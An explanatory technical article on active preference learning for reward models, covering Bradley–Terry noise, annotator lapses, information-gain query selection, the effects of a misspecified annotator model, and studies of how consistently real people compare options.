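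To speed up sampling from the posterior, Biyik and colleagues replace the Bradley–Terry probability with min(1, exp(Δ)) for the first option and min(1, exp(−Δ)) for the second. Both values are 1 at a tie, so they are not true probabilities. With this substitute, choosing the first reply in query B no longer favours θ₁ over θ₂, because both hypotheses give that answer a value of 1.

#### Lapses

Neither curve allows for an annotator who sometimes does not look. If the annotator answers at random in a share λ of cases and otherwise follows Bradley–Terry, then

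P(first chosen) = (1 − λ) / (1 + exp(−βΔ)) + λ/2

With λ = 0.1, this probability always lies between 0.05 and 0.95. Even when the margin is very large, the annotator gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, so a two-way answer can carry at most 1 − h(0.05) = 0.71 bits.

A known lapse rate lowers some scores by a larger proportion than others. At β = 1, a 10% lapse rate lowers query A's score by 19% (from 0.044 to 0.035) and query B's by 29% (from 0.260 to 0.184). The difference is larger when the learner already has a good idea of the margin. A query centred on a tie then loses 19% of its score, while one centred on a margin of 4 loses 77%. An upset at a margin of 4 would be strong evidence if the annotator were always attentive, but it is probably a lapse if the annotator can lapse. Allowing for lapses therefore moves the learner towards closer comparisons, and A overtakes B at a β of about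 2.6 instead of 3.

Lapses do not always ruin the final result. Jayasinghe and colleagues replaced 30% of simulated outcomes with random choices, at moderate noise, and the rankings barely got worse. By the formula above, lapses at that rate would roughly halve the information in a near-tie, so the comparisons probably contained more information than the rankings needed.

#### Noise that depends on the query

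Canal and colleagues let the error rate depend on the options as well as the margin. In their model, people and items are points in the same space, and a person prefers the nearer of two items. They try three rules for the noise constant k of a pair of items a distance d apart: the same for every pair, proportional to 1/d, or decaying as exp(−2d).

For an evenly balanced query with a small posterior spread, the score is proportional to (kd)², where d is the distance between the items and the noise rule sets k. If k is constant, the score is highest for the items furthest apart. If k is proportional to 1/d, the distance cancels out and the score depends only on the direction of the comparison. If k decays exponentially with distance, the score peaks at a distance of one half, so moderate contrasts score higher than extreme ones.

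All three rules could plausibly describe people. Two very different dishes may be easy to compare because the contrast is obvious, or hard because they have so little in common. Canal and colleagues fitted the overall scale of k for each rule to 958,479 crowdsourced judgements of which foods are alike. Those judgements are about similarity, so they are only indirect evidence of how reliably people choose which food they would rather eat.

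Merker and colleagues vary the noise by feature. Their robot gives each feature its own multiplier, and a multiplier of zero means the robot assumes the person ignores that feature. Before each query, the robot sets the multipliers so that the answer counts as evidence about the features it still needs to learn. Comparisons between trajectories that differ in those features then score higher on mutual information.

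The large trade-off has a margin of 4 under θ₁ and −4 under θ₂. If R assumes that the annotator will ignore brevity, the margin under θ₂ becomes zero. The query's score then falls from 0.870 bits to 0.260, the same as query B's, although the replies have not changed. The lower score depends on R's assumption, and people may not really restrict their attention in this way.

#### An "about equal" answer

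Designers can also change which answers are allowed. Bıyık and colleagues add an "about equal" option for differences too small to notice. A parameter δ sets the smallest perceivable difference, and with β = 1 the model is

P(first) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − Δ))

P(second) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + Δ))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(first) × P(second)

At δ = 0, the response model reduces to Bradley–Terry. At δ = 1, the value they used, an annotator says "about equal" 46% of the time when the margin is 0 and 4% of the time when it is 4.

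The new option raises some scores much more than others:

| Query | Two answers | With "about equal", δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.044 | 0.050 |
| B | 0.260 | 0.411 |
| Large trade-off | 0.870 | 0.902 |
| Identical replies | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Query B gains most because the two hypotheses disagree about whether its replies are tied, and the new "about equal" answer gives evidence on that point. In query A, the margins are the same size under both hypotheses, so "about equal" is equally likely under each and does not help to tell them apart.

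Bıyık and colleagues found that simulated users gave fewer wrong answers with this option and that the robot learned faster. The robot still learned faster when it also had to infer each user's δ, drawn between 0 and 2. These users followed the assumed model exactly. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* also finds in simulations that letting people report indecision can considerably reduce the number of queries needed.

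### Does information gain ask easy questions?

Bıyık and colleagues introduced information gain to robotics as a way of asking easy questions. They wanted to replace volume removal, which can choose to compare a trajectory with itself. With K options, volume removal's objective has a maximum of 1 − 1/K, which it reaches whenever all the answers are equally likely on average, as they are for identical trajectories. Under information gain, the same comparison scores zero, the lowest possible score.

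Adding an "about equal" answer stops identical trajectories from being volume removal's best choice, since the three answers are no longer equally likely. But in the two-hypothesis example with δ = 1, volume removal still ranks a reply compared with itself above the two most informative queries. It gives 0.650 to query A, 0.642 to identical replies, 0.545 to B and 0.538 to the large trade-off. In Bıyık and colleagues' simulations, information gain still outperformed volume removal when both rules could use the extra answer.

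Their studies with people measured how easy the questions felt. Participants first ranked the task's features, described in plain language, to encourage consistent answers. After each question, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the choice was easy, and said whether they could tell the two options apart. Volume removal got lower ratings for ease. It also produced several pairs that people could not tell apart, significantly more than information gain did in the two simulated tasks. The researchers could not check whether people answered correctly, because nobody knew the participants' true weights.

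Only the simulations, where the true weights were known, show that information gain leads to fewer wrong answers. However, the simulated users made their errors according to R, mostly on near-ties, and information gain used the same R to avoid near-ties. The result confirms that the method works as designed, but it is not evidence that people also make their mistakes mostly on near-ties.

A later experiment compared information gain with random queries, which these studies did not do. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) asked ten people to teach a robot arm a version of mini-golf in which each person had secretly assigned scores to eight targets. After 15 questions chosen by information gain, a Gaussian process predicted 74% of the person's answers to new random questions, against 62% after 15 random questions. People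 also rated the shot it learned at 6.9 out of 9, against 5.1 with random questions. The sample is small, with only five test questions per person, but it shows that an assumed probit model can be close enough to the truth for the questions it selects to work better than random ones. The participants did not rate how easy the questions were.

In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) say that choosing one query at a time by information gain is not guaranteed to come close to the best sequence. The 2019 paper, of which this is the journal version, included a proof of that guarantee, but they say the property behind the proof does not carry over to a learner that adapts to each answer. Volume removal has such a guarantee, but only for the volume it removes. In *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, Myers, Bıyık and colleagues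 (2021) agree that greedy information gain can do far worse than the best strategy in contrived cases, but they use it because volume removal does much worse in practice.

Whether easy questions have higher information gain depends entirely on R. Suppose the robot has to learn a person's preferred speed, between 0 and 10 metres per second, and the reward falls by one point for every metre per second away from that speed. The robot can ask the person to compare 4.9 with 5.1, as before, or 2.5 with 7.5. Both questions split the range in half.

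| Assumed annotator | 4.9 or 5.1? | 2.5 or 7.5? |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, β = 1 | 0.007 | 0.74 |
| Bradley–Terry, β = 10 | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| Never errs | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Errs 10% of the time at any margin | 0.53 | 0.53 |

With β = 1, the easy question scores about a hundred times as high as the hard one. If we assume the annotator never errs, the scores are equal. The last row shows that adding the same noise to every candidate does not restore the preference for the easy question. Information gain is lower for hard questions only when R assigns them more noise than easy ones.

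The simulations behind the "easy questions" result assumed a lot of noise on near-ties. Bıyık and colleagues scaled each feature to unit variance, gave the weight vector a length of 1 and left β at 1. If the features are uncorrelated, a typical random pair then has a margin of about 1.4, at which Bradley–Terry predicts an error one time in five. A much more careful annotator could answer finer questions reliably, and this response model would undervalue those questions.

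Under R, a comparison is also difficult only when the margin is small. Two long technical answers can take minutes to read and check, but Bradley–Terry still makes the comparison easy if one answer is much better. The score doesn't account for this difficulty unless a designer subtracts a penalty for reading time or changes R so that choices between long answers are noisier. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of their model of the human limits their method, and suggest learning that model separately for each user.

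## What goes wrong when the annotator does not follow the assumed model?

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, describe a wrong model as having a double impact on active learning, because it distorts both the choice of queries and the interpretation of the answers. Designers normally use one response model for both jobs, as Zhou and Biyik do with Bradley–Terry, but using a different model for each shows the effect of each error separately.

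### Wrong scores and wrong updates

Take the two equally likely hypotheses from before, θ₁ (only accuracy counts) and θ₂ (only brevity counts), and a pool that holds just query A, with a feature difference of (0.5, −0.5), and query B, with (4, 0). The annotator really has β = 1. A learner that computes its scores with β = 1 asks B, and one that uses β = 10 asks A. Either learner can then update with either value. After one answer, averaged over both hypotheses, the results are:

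| β used to choose | β used to update | Query asked | Learner's confidence in the hypothesis it favours | How often that hypothesis is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B | 74% | 74% |
| 10 | 1 | A | 62% | 62% |
| 1 | 10 | B | 75% | 74% |
| 10 | 10 | A | 99% | 62% |

If the learner uses the wrong annotator model only to choose queries, it asks poor questions and needs more answers, but it still updates correctly on them. It picks each query using answers it already has, so the choice adds no evidence about θ, and Bayes' rule with the right response model gives the right posterior for any query. If it keeps choosing with β = 10, it keeps asking A and needs roughly 38 answers to become 99% sure. With B, it would need about 8 if θ₁ is true and 4 if θ₂ is.

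The table understates the problem when only the update is wrong. An annotator who cares only about accuracy picks the worse reply in B 1.8% of the time. Under the response model with β = 10, the probability of that slip is about 4 in a billion billion, so a single slip nearly rules out θ₁. If the learner asks B ten times, it ends up favouring the wrong hypothesis for 17% of these annotators, compared with about 1% if it updates with β = 1. After 100 answers with β = 10, the share rises to 54%, because each correct answer only doubles the odds on θ₁ and the slips accumulate.

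With both errors together, the learner is badly overconfident after a single answer. A high assumed β leads the learner to favour close comparisons, where real annotators err most, and then to treat the answers as nearly certain to be correct.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, simulated the same four combinations on grid navigation tasks. Their robot could ask for a comparison, a demonstration, or a signal to stop partway along a path, so it chose the kind of feedback as well as the individual question. In one setting, the simulated person compared very reliably (β = 10) and demonstrated very badly (β = 0.1), while the robot assumed β = 1 for everything. The β used for choosing made a large difference here, because a robot with the wrong value failed to favour comparisons. In another setting, the robot assumed β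 = 10 when the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stop signals, and the β used for updating mattered more. Which error is more serious therefore depends on the setting. These results don't show how large the selection effect is when every query is a comparison, because much of the effect here came from asking for the wrong kind of feedback.

### Expecting too few errors

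In the last row of the table, where β = 10, query A scores 0.94 bits, so under the learner's model one answer should almost determine which hypothesis is true. If the annotator picks the first reply, the odds on θ₁ go from even to 148 to 1, because the model gives that answer a probability of 0.9933 under θ₁ and 0.0067 under θ₂. The real annotator picks the first reply 62% of the time under θ₁ and 38% under θ₂, which justifies odds of only 1.65 to 1. The learner therefore gives θ₁ a probability above 99% when it should be about 62%.

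The learner would need ten more answers on one side than the other to justify odds of 148 to 1. With this annotator, that takes about 40 answers to A on average.

The same mistake keeps the learner from finding out. After one answer, the score of A drops from 0.94 bits to 0.04, and B scores even less. If the learner only asks queries that score at least 0.1 bits, it stops there. If the pool contains questions about some other feature, it asks those instead and does not revisit the choice between accuracy and brevity. With the right β, the score of A would have fallen only from 0.044 to 0.041, because the learner would have learned very little from one answer to a close comparison.

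Early mistakes do the most damage. *Bayesian adaptive method for estimating speed–accuracy tradeoff functions of multiple task conditions* makes this point about perception experiments that use previous responses to choose each trial. These experiments gain most of their information in the first few trials, so an accidental wrong response there has a large effect on the estimate. Someone new to a comparison task is also more likely to make such a mistake at the start.

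Theory supports assuming too much noise rather than too little, at least in a simpler setting. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) analyses a learner that searches a finite list for the one correct hypothesis by asking yes-or-no questions on which the weighted hypotheses split as evenly as possible. Each answer is wrong with probability at most α, and the learner updates as if the error rate were a fixed value a. If a is at least α, the expected odds against the correct hypothesis never rise, whichever questions the learner asks. If a is strictly greater than α and the questions are suitably related, the chance of choosing a wrong hypothesis falls exponentially. The proof gives no such guarantee when a is below α, because the update is too aggressive.

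The guaranteed rate is highest when the learner overstates the noise. If one answer in ten is wrong, the formula gives the highest rate at an assumed error rate of 25%. This is a property of the bound and doesn't mean that a learner that assumes the correct error rate is slow. The theorem also requires α to be below one half. Under Bradley–Terry, the error rate approaches one half as the margin shrinks, so the theorem covers a pool of comparisons only if it contains no ties.

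### Expecting too many errors

On query A, the opposite error wastes answers but does not mislead the learner. If the learner assumes β = 0.25, each answer moves the odds by a factor of 1.13 instead of 1.65. The learner needs a lead of 37 answers for one hypothesis before it is 99% sure, when a lead of 10 would be enough.

Ghosal and colleagues found the same asymmetry in their simulations: overestimating β hurt much more than underestimating it. They recommend guessing low when no good estimate is available. Two of their three supporting propositions are that the learner becomes more confident as the assumed β rises, and that the probability of a person's mistaken answer under the true reward function shrinks exponentially with the assumed β. Both fit the example above, where assuming β = 10 made an ordinary mistake nearly impossible under the model.

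Their remaining proposition, which is not true in general, is that if a person never errs, the true reward function is a maximum-likelihood estimate for any assumed β. This means that no other reward function makes the observed answers more probable. The proposition fails when another reward function gives the chosen option a larger margin.

In the query with a feature difference of (1, 3), the first reply is better under both hypotheses. The learner assumes β = 1, so it predicts that someone who cares only about accuracy will pick the first reply 73% of the time, and someone who cares only about brevity 95% of the time. If the annotator cares only about accuracy but is more careful than the learner assumes, with β = 3, they also pick the first reply 95% of the time. Their answers then match the learner's prediction for someone who cares only about brevity, and after about 27 answers, on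 average, the learner assigns 99% probability to the wrong hypothesis. BALD does not prevent this. If the pool contains this query and A, BALD selects this one every time because its score is always higher.

A low β is still the safer guess, because it makes every update smaller, including the bad ones. But it protects the learner only when the learner can distinguish an annotator who is more reliable than assumed from one who has different preferences.

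### When the size of the rewards absorbs the error

The learner in that example got stuck because it allowed only two values of θ, both of length 1. With larger weights allowed, it would have found that θ = (3, 0) fits the careful annotator perfectly. Bradley–Terry depends only on β times the margin, so a learner that can rescale the weights can compensate for a wrong β. With true weights (1, 0), a true β of 1 and an assumed β of 10, the learned weights converge to (0.1, 0). Every option then has a tenth of its true reward, but the rankings and predicted probabilities are correct.

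The compensation takes time, so a learner whose prior puts the weights near 1 is overconfident at first and chooses its early queries accordingly. This error in its choices disappears as the answers bring the weights down. The wrong scale can also cause trouble later if a developer adds the learned reward to something measured in fixed units, such as a penalty for energy use.

Limits on the length of the weight vector can keep the weights from compensating for a wrong β. If the designer fixes the length at 1, the weights cannot compensate for an assumed β that is too high or too low. If the designer only caps the length at 1, as Biyik and colleagues do, the weights can shrink to compensate for a β that is too high but cannot grow to compensate for one that is too low. When the weights cannot grow enough, the learner may rotate them instead. For the (1, 3) query and the careful annotator,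 (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) both satisfy the cap and fit the answers perfectly, but the true weights (1, 0) do not fit perfectly. A single scale also cannot correct two different errors at once, such as an assumed β that is too high for one annotator and too low for another.

Researchers in psychophysics face a similar problem when they measure how strong a stimulus must be before a person notices it. They fit a curve with a threshold, which they want to know, and a slope, which corresponds to β. *Efficient estimation of stereo thresholds* explains that experimenters often fix the slope because estimating it takes many more trials, and that a wrong value can bias the threshold estimate. *Fitting the psychometric function* adds that experimenters often have no justification for the slope they use and often don't check how well it fits.

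### When no value of θ fits

Rescaling can sometimes correct a wrong β because the response curve still has the right shape, but it cannot correct a curve whose shape is wrong. In that case, the learner still converges, but the result depends on which queries it asks.

Suppose the learner asks query q in a share π(q) of cases and collects a very large number of answers. It ends up with the θ that minimises

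Σ_q π(q) · KL( R*(· | q) ‖ R(· | q, θ) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a predicted distribution is from the real one. If the annotator picks the first option with probability p and the response model predicts r, the divergence is p log(p/r) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − r)), which is zero only when r = p. It appears here because, as lecture notes from Stanford explain, the average log-probability that a model gives to the data equals a constant minus this divergence, so the θ that makes the answers most probable also minimizes the divergence.

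We can call this θ the best-fitting parameter. When the response model is right, the true θ makes every term in the sum zero, so the shares π(q) don't matter as long as the queries are varied enough to identify θ. When the model is wrong, every θ leaves some terms above zero, and the shares determine which of them get the most weight.

#### An annotator who sometimes answers at random

For example, an annotator might care about one feature, with a true weight of 2, and answer at random 10% of the time. The learner fits a plain Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, which does not account for random answers. If every query has the same feature difference, the fitted weight is the log-odds of the annotator's actual answers, including the random ones, divided by that difference.

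| Feature difference | True margin | Better option chosen | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 70.8% | 1.77 |
| 1 | 2 | 84.3% | 1.68 |
| 2 | 4 | 93.4% | 1.32 |
| 3 | 6 | 94.8% | 0.97 |
| 6 | 12 | 95.0% | 0.49 |

Lapses cap the annotator's reliability at 95%, which is a log-odds of 2.94. Bradley–Terry has no such cap, so the learner can fit a 5% error rate on a lopsided pair only by underestimating how lopsided the pair is. If half the queries have a difference of 1 and half a difference of 3, the fitted weight is 1.19.

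Shrinking weights by different amounts can change rankings, although shrinking the weight in a one-feature reward does not. Suppose that accuracy and brevity each have a true weight of 2, and that the replies in the pool differ by 1 when they differ in accuracy and by 3 when they differ in brevity. The learner estimates a weight of 1.68 for accuracy and 0.97 for brevity, so accuracy appears 1.7 times as important as brevity. If one reply is better than another by 1 on accuracy and worse by 1.5 on brevity, its true margin is −1, but the learner computes +0.23 and ranks it higher. Changing β cannot correct this, because it rescales both weights by the same factor.

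Psychophysicists found the same effect in real response curves. In *The Psychometric Function I*, Wichmann and Hill show that ignoring lapses can bias the fitted curve considerably, by an amount that depends heavily on which stimulus strengths the experimenter used. They also report that letting the lapse rate vary during fitting almost removes the bias. Prins tried to replicate that result in 2012 but found that significant biases remained in both the threshold and the slope, especially when an adaptive method had chosen the stimuli.

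#### An annotator who notices what the learner assumes away

A wrong assumption about which features the annotator notices can reverse the sign of a fitted weight, whereas lapses shrink it. Suppose that accuracy and brevity both have a true weight of 1, and the learner uses the per-feature multipliers of Merker and colleagues to model the annotator as ignoring brevity. It shows the annotator a pair in which the first reply is better by 1 on accuracy and worse by 4 on brevity. The annotator notices both features, so the first reply's true margin is −3 and the second reply wins 95% of the time. The learner attributes this preference entirely to accuracy and fits accuracy a weight of −3 instead of 1.

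The same assumption would have been harmless if the two replies had been equally long. But a difference in a feature the model ignores does not change the assumed answer probabilities, so the BALD score does not help the learner avoid the misleading pair. Merker and colleagues' simulated teacher answered as their robot assumed, so their experiments could not reveal this problem.

### The classical results

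Statisticians worked out most of this theory long before anyone applied it to reward models. In *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, Berk (1966) proved that, under certain conditions, a posterior built on a wrong model becomes confined to a set of parameter values as data accumulate. That set can contain more than one value, and the posterior need not converge within it.

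The two-hypothesis learner can behave in this way. Suppose A is the only query available and the annotator values accuracy and brevity equally. The margin is then zero and every answer is a coin flip. Both hypotheses are equally wrong, so the log-odds between them follow a random walk. At β = 1, there is a 37% chance that the learner assigns more than 99% probability to one of them after 100 answers. If it keeps receiving answers, it will eventually assign more than 99% probability to the other.

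*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (White, 1982) brought together the non-Bayesian theory. When the model is wrong, the maximum-likelihood estimate still converges to a well-defined limit, but that limit may not be the quantity the researcher wanted, and the standard significance tests are no longer valid. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the Bayesian result to models with infinitely many parameters, showing that the posterior concentrates near the points with the smallest divergence from the truth. Gaussian process reward models also have infinitely many parameters, but the theorem assumes a random sample, which BALD does not provide.

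#### What the posterior reports

A wrong model also affects how sure the learner is of its answer. Under a correct model, the width of the posterior matches how much the estimate would vary if someone repeated the experiment. *How to Tell That Your Model Is Wrong; and, What Happens Afterwards*, Shalizi's review of White's later book, explains that this match depends on two ways of computing the Fisher information giving the same result. Under a wrong model, they generally don't. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) shows that the posterior can then be either too narrow or too wide. According to *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020), the share of 95% intervals that contain the target value can then be arbitrarily far from 95%.

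In the lapse example, suppose the learner collects 500 answers at a feature difference of 1 and 500 at a difference of 3. Its posterior for the weight has a mean near 1.19 and a standard deviation of 0.07. Across repeated experiments, the estimate's standard deviation would be about 18% larger than that. The bias is a much bigger error, since the true weight of 2 is more than ten standard deviations above the posterior mean. More answers of the same kind would only narrow the posterior around 1.19.

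#### Choosing the data

These theorems take the data distribution as given, but an active learner chooses it. Sugiyama's *Active Learning for Misspecified Models* analyses this case for linear regression, where the expected error is the sum of a variance and a squared bias. With n data points, the variance is proportional to 1/n. If the model misses the true function by an amount δ and the learner ignores the mismatch between training and test points, the squared bias is of order δ² and does not shrink as n grows. The usual way of choosing data minimises only the variance, so it is justified only when δ is small compared with 1/√n, and a model that is accurate enough for 100 data points may not be accurate enough for 10,000.

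Sugiyama's toy example fits a quadratic to a curve with a cubic term of size δ, using 100 points. Choosing the points cut the error by about half at δ = 0, raised it by about a quarter at δ = 0.04, and made it 44 times as large at δ = 0.5. The curves for δ = 0 and δ = 0.04 look almost the same on a graph.

*Active learning for misspecified generalized linear models* (Bach) covers the case closest to reward learning. A generalized linear model passes a weighted sum of features through a fixed curve. Bradley–Terry with a linear reward is one, since it is logistic regression on the feature differences. Bach shows that when the model is wrong, choosing training data from a different distribution than the one the model will be used on can leave a bias that no amount of data removes.

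If the model of the annotator is right, the estimate has the same limit whatever data the learner chooses. If the model is wrong, the learner can still recover the best fit for the target distribution by weighting each data point by its frequency in that distribution divided by how often the learner samples it. These weights require every possible query to have some chance of selection, but BALD always takes the top-scoring query, which gives most of the others no chance.

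*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) extends the argument to the score that BALD uses. It defines active learning bias as the extra prediction error, compared with the best-fitting model for the target distribution, that a learner has because it chose its own data. In the paper's simplest illustration, a learner fits a straight line to data from the curve x². The line fits tolerably if the points come from the whole range, but if they come from only part of it, the line fits those points well and predicts badly elsewhere. A learner that fits x² itself does well in both cases. In the paper's simulations, including one of preference learning, this bias grew as the model got worse and shrank when the model assumed more noise.

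However, the weight that best fits the target distribution may differ from the true weight. In the lapse example, suppose the reward model will be used on pairs with a feature difference of 3. Asking about such pairs gives a weight of 0.97, which matches how often the annotator gives each answer, lapses included. Asking about pairs with small differences gives a weight much closer to the true value of 2, but that weight predicts answers on the target pairs less accurately. A developer who wants to know what people value, rather than what they will choose, may prefer queries that don't represent the target distribution.

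### When the estimate chooses the next query

In linear regression with a fixed noise level, the most informative next point does not depend on the answers so far. Sloman and colleagues point out that an experimenter could choose all the points in advance. Answers collected under a wrong model therefore can't distort the choice of later points. But with comparisons, the score depends on how predictable each answer is, which the learner judges from its current estimate. An error in the estimate therefore changes the next query, and the answer to that query changes the estimate again.

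When a learner has estimated a single weight fairly precisely, the BALD score is highest where βΔ is about 2.4, so with β = 1 the learner chooses a query whose feature difference is 2.4 divided by the estimated weight. Suppose the learner in the lapse example starts with the true weight of 2, collects many answers at each step, and refits the weight to the latest ones.

| Step | Current estimate | Feature difference it asks for | New estimate |
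|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 1.62 |
| 2 | 1.62 | 1.48 | 1.53 |
| 3 | 1.53 | 1.57 | 1.49 |
| 4 | 1.49 | 1.61 | 1.48 |

Lapses lower the estimated weight, so the learner chooses queries with larger differences. Lapses distort the answers to these queries even more, which lowers the estimate again. The estimate settles at 1.47, with queries at a difference of 1.63, and it reaches the same point from a starting estimate of 1. Keeping the earlier answers slows the process but doesn't change where it ends.

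At that point the annotator's answers don't reveal the mistake, because the learner correctly predicts that the annotator will pick the better option 91.7% of the time. The mistake would show only at other differences. At a difference of 3, for instance, the learner predicts 98.8%, but the annotator picks the better option 94.8% of the time. BALD doesn't choose queries there, because under the learner's model the answers are too predictable to be useful.

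With a 10% lapse rate, the loop does limited damage. The estimated weight ends up about a quarter too low, and if the pool contains pairs with the preferred difference on every feature, the weights of equally important features shrink equally. Preferring pairs with a margin of 2.4 even helps, because it steers the learner away from the very lopsided pairs that distort the estimate most.

That protection disappears at a higher lapse rate. The learner settles only if it finds queries on which the annotator is 91.7% reliable, and an annotator who answers at random more than about 17% of the time is never that reliable, however large the difference. With 20% lapses, the estimate goes from 2 to 1.34, 1.11, 0.96 and 0.86, and keeps falling as the learner asks about larger differences, until the pool contains no larger ones. If the largest available difference is 6, the learner ends with a weight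 of 0.37 for a feature whose true weight is 2. A second, equally important feature that cannot vary by more than 1 would get a weight of 1.42, so the learner would rate it almost four times as important as the first.

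## How do real annotators depart from the model, and can the learner infer how?

The 10% and 20% lapse rates in the last examples were made up. Real rates are hard to find because in most preference datasets nobody answers the same question twice, and one answer isn't enough to tell a slip from an opinion. The most useful evidence comes from the few studies in which people answer the same question more than once.

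### Answers that change

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Each person judged 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled. In the larger of two studies, 52 people gave enough answers to analyse. They departed from their own usual choice at most 1% of the time on the three repeated pairs meant to be easy, and 12% to 14% of the time on the three meant to be close. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer to a repeated pair.

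This is broadly what Bradley–Terry predicts. The researchers fitted the model to each person's answers and found that, on the close pairs, people were more consistent when the fitted gap between the patients was larger (a correlation of 0.43). Haste doesn't seem to explain the unusual answers, which took longer (13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one of the pairs). The easy pairs also limit how common lapses can have been. Someone who answers at random in a share λ of cases departs from their usual choice in at least λ/2 of all cases, so λ was at most about 2%. But the researchers had already dropped every session in which a participant failed an attention check, so this figure describes people who were paying attention.

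Choices between chatbot replies look less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared replies to their own past ChatGPT queries and repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same reply both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. If every answer independently had the same chance of picking the person's favourite, that chance would be 80%, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. At β = 1, this corresponds to a margin of about 1.4.

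Replies that people had first called "much better" won again 74% of the time three days later, and "slightly better" ones 59%. Bradley–Terry predicts a difference in this direction, though with 46 and 29 comparisons it could easily be chance. The model is harder to reconcile with the quarter of strong preferences that were not repeated. Either "much better" is a poor measure of the margin, or many of the changes have nothing to do with near-ties.

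People's weights may vary from one question to the next. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) calls this "preference noise" and distinguishes it from "response noise", which enters after a person has weighed up the options. In the paper's model of preference noise, the person draws fresh weights for each comparison from a normal distribution around their usual ones. Doubling the feature difference between the options then doubles both the margin and the error in it, so the answer is no more reliable. Under Bradley–Terry the answer would be more reliable, so a learner that assumes Bradley–Terry will overvalue large contrasts. In the paper's simulations, BALD kept its advantage over random queries under response noise and lost nearly all of it under preference noise.

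Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions on every possible pair of patients. With logistic regression, the models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 82.7% of pairs. For a simulated person who followed a fixed rule without error, they agreed on 89.3%, so more than half of the disagreement comes from fitting a model to 60 answers. The rest could come from shifting weights or ordinary noise, which the comparison can't separate because the simulated person made no errors.

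### Attention, position and length

There is little data on annotator inattention. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of 972 judgments (16%) for incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. Because that figure combines all these causes, it is not a lapse rate.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether annotators would notice if their answers were switched. Fifty people chose between pairs of replies and then explained each choice. On four trials per person, the explanation page showed the reply they had rejected as the one they had picked. They failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and some praised the reply they had turned down. Asking annotators to explain their choices afterwards is therefore a poor way to catch wrong labels, though the result doesn't mean that the original choices were careless.

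On average, the order of the replies appears to matter little to people. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), which used 27,734 comparisons in randomised order, humans chose the second reply almost exactly half the time, while all three language models tested as judges chose it more than half the time. The human average could still hide some people who favour the first reply and others who favour the second.

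Length has a clearer effect. People chose the longer reply in 60.2% of the comparisons in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of language-model judges. If length were the only thing that mattered, that rate would imply a reward margin of about 0.4. Bradley–Terry can represent this preference by giving length a weight in the reward. The percentage alone doesn't show whether length belongs there, because people may choose longer replies for their additional content.

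Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found errors that lean in one direction. They looked in two public datasets for people who had scored the same or similar material more than once. In one, an annotator scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In the other, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, and 16.7% of the pairs of ratings for prompts with the same meaning but different wording were more than 30 points apart. People score less consistently than they compare, so these rates probably overstate the problem for pairwise data.

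More importantly, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the other half did. A low β makes answers more random without favouring either side, but these annotators' answers differed systematically, perhaps because their opinions did. Excluding the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

### Different values, and judgments about something else

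On one of Boerstler and colleagues' close pairs, the group's answers split 53 to 47, yet individuals made their own usual choice 86% of the time on average. A learner that pools the answers fits a margin of about 0.1, nearly a tie, while a typical individual has a margin of about 1.8 in one direction or the other. The pooled learner treats the disagreement between individuals as noise, and once it has estimated the near-tie precisely, BALD scores the pair close to zero. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) raises the same objection to an earlier system that reduced everybody's answers to a single set of patient scores.

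Pooled preferences can still be very stable. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected preferences about how chatbots place advertisements in their replies. It repeatedly split its human data into random halves, and the two halves agreed closely, with a reliability of about 0.97. This is good evidence that the average is reproducible, but it doesn't show that any individual resembles it.

People may also judge something other than the quantity in the formula. For clips of behaviour, the usual model takes the margin to be the difference in total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people respond instead to regret, which is how far each clip falls short of the best available behaviour. Suppose each step earns a reward of −1 until a vehicle reaches its goal. In one clip the vehicle takes two steps towards the goal,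 and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips total −2, so the usual model predicts that people will prefer each equally often. The first clip has a regret of 0 and the second has a regret of 4, because the vehicle wastes two steps and needs two more to undo them. The regret model with β = 1 therefore predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first.

If the two clips also have identical features, the usual model gives them a margin of zero under every θ. Their BALD score is then zero, so the learner will never select the comparison that would best expose its mistake.

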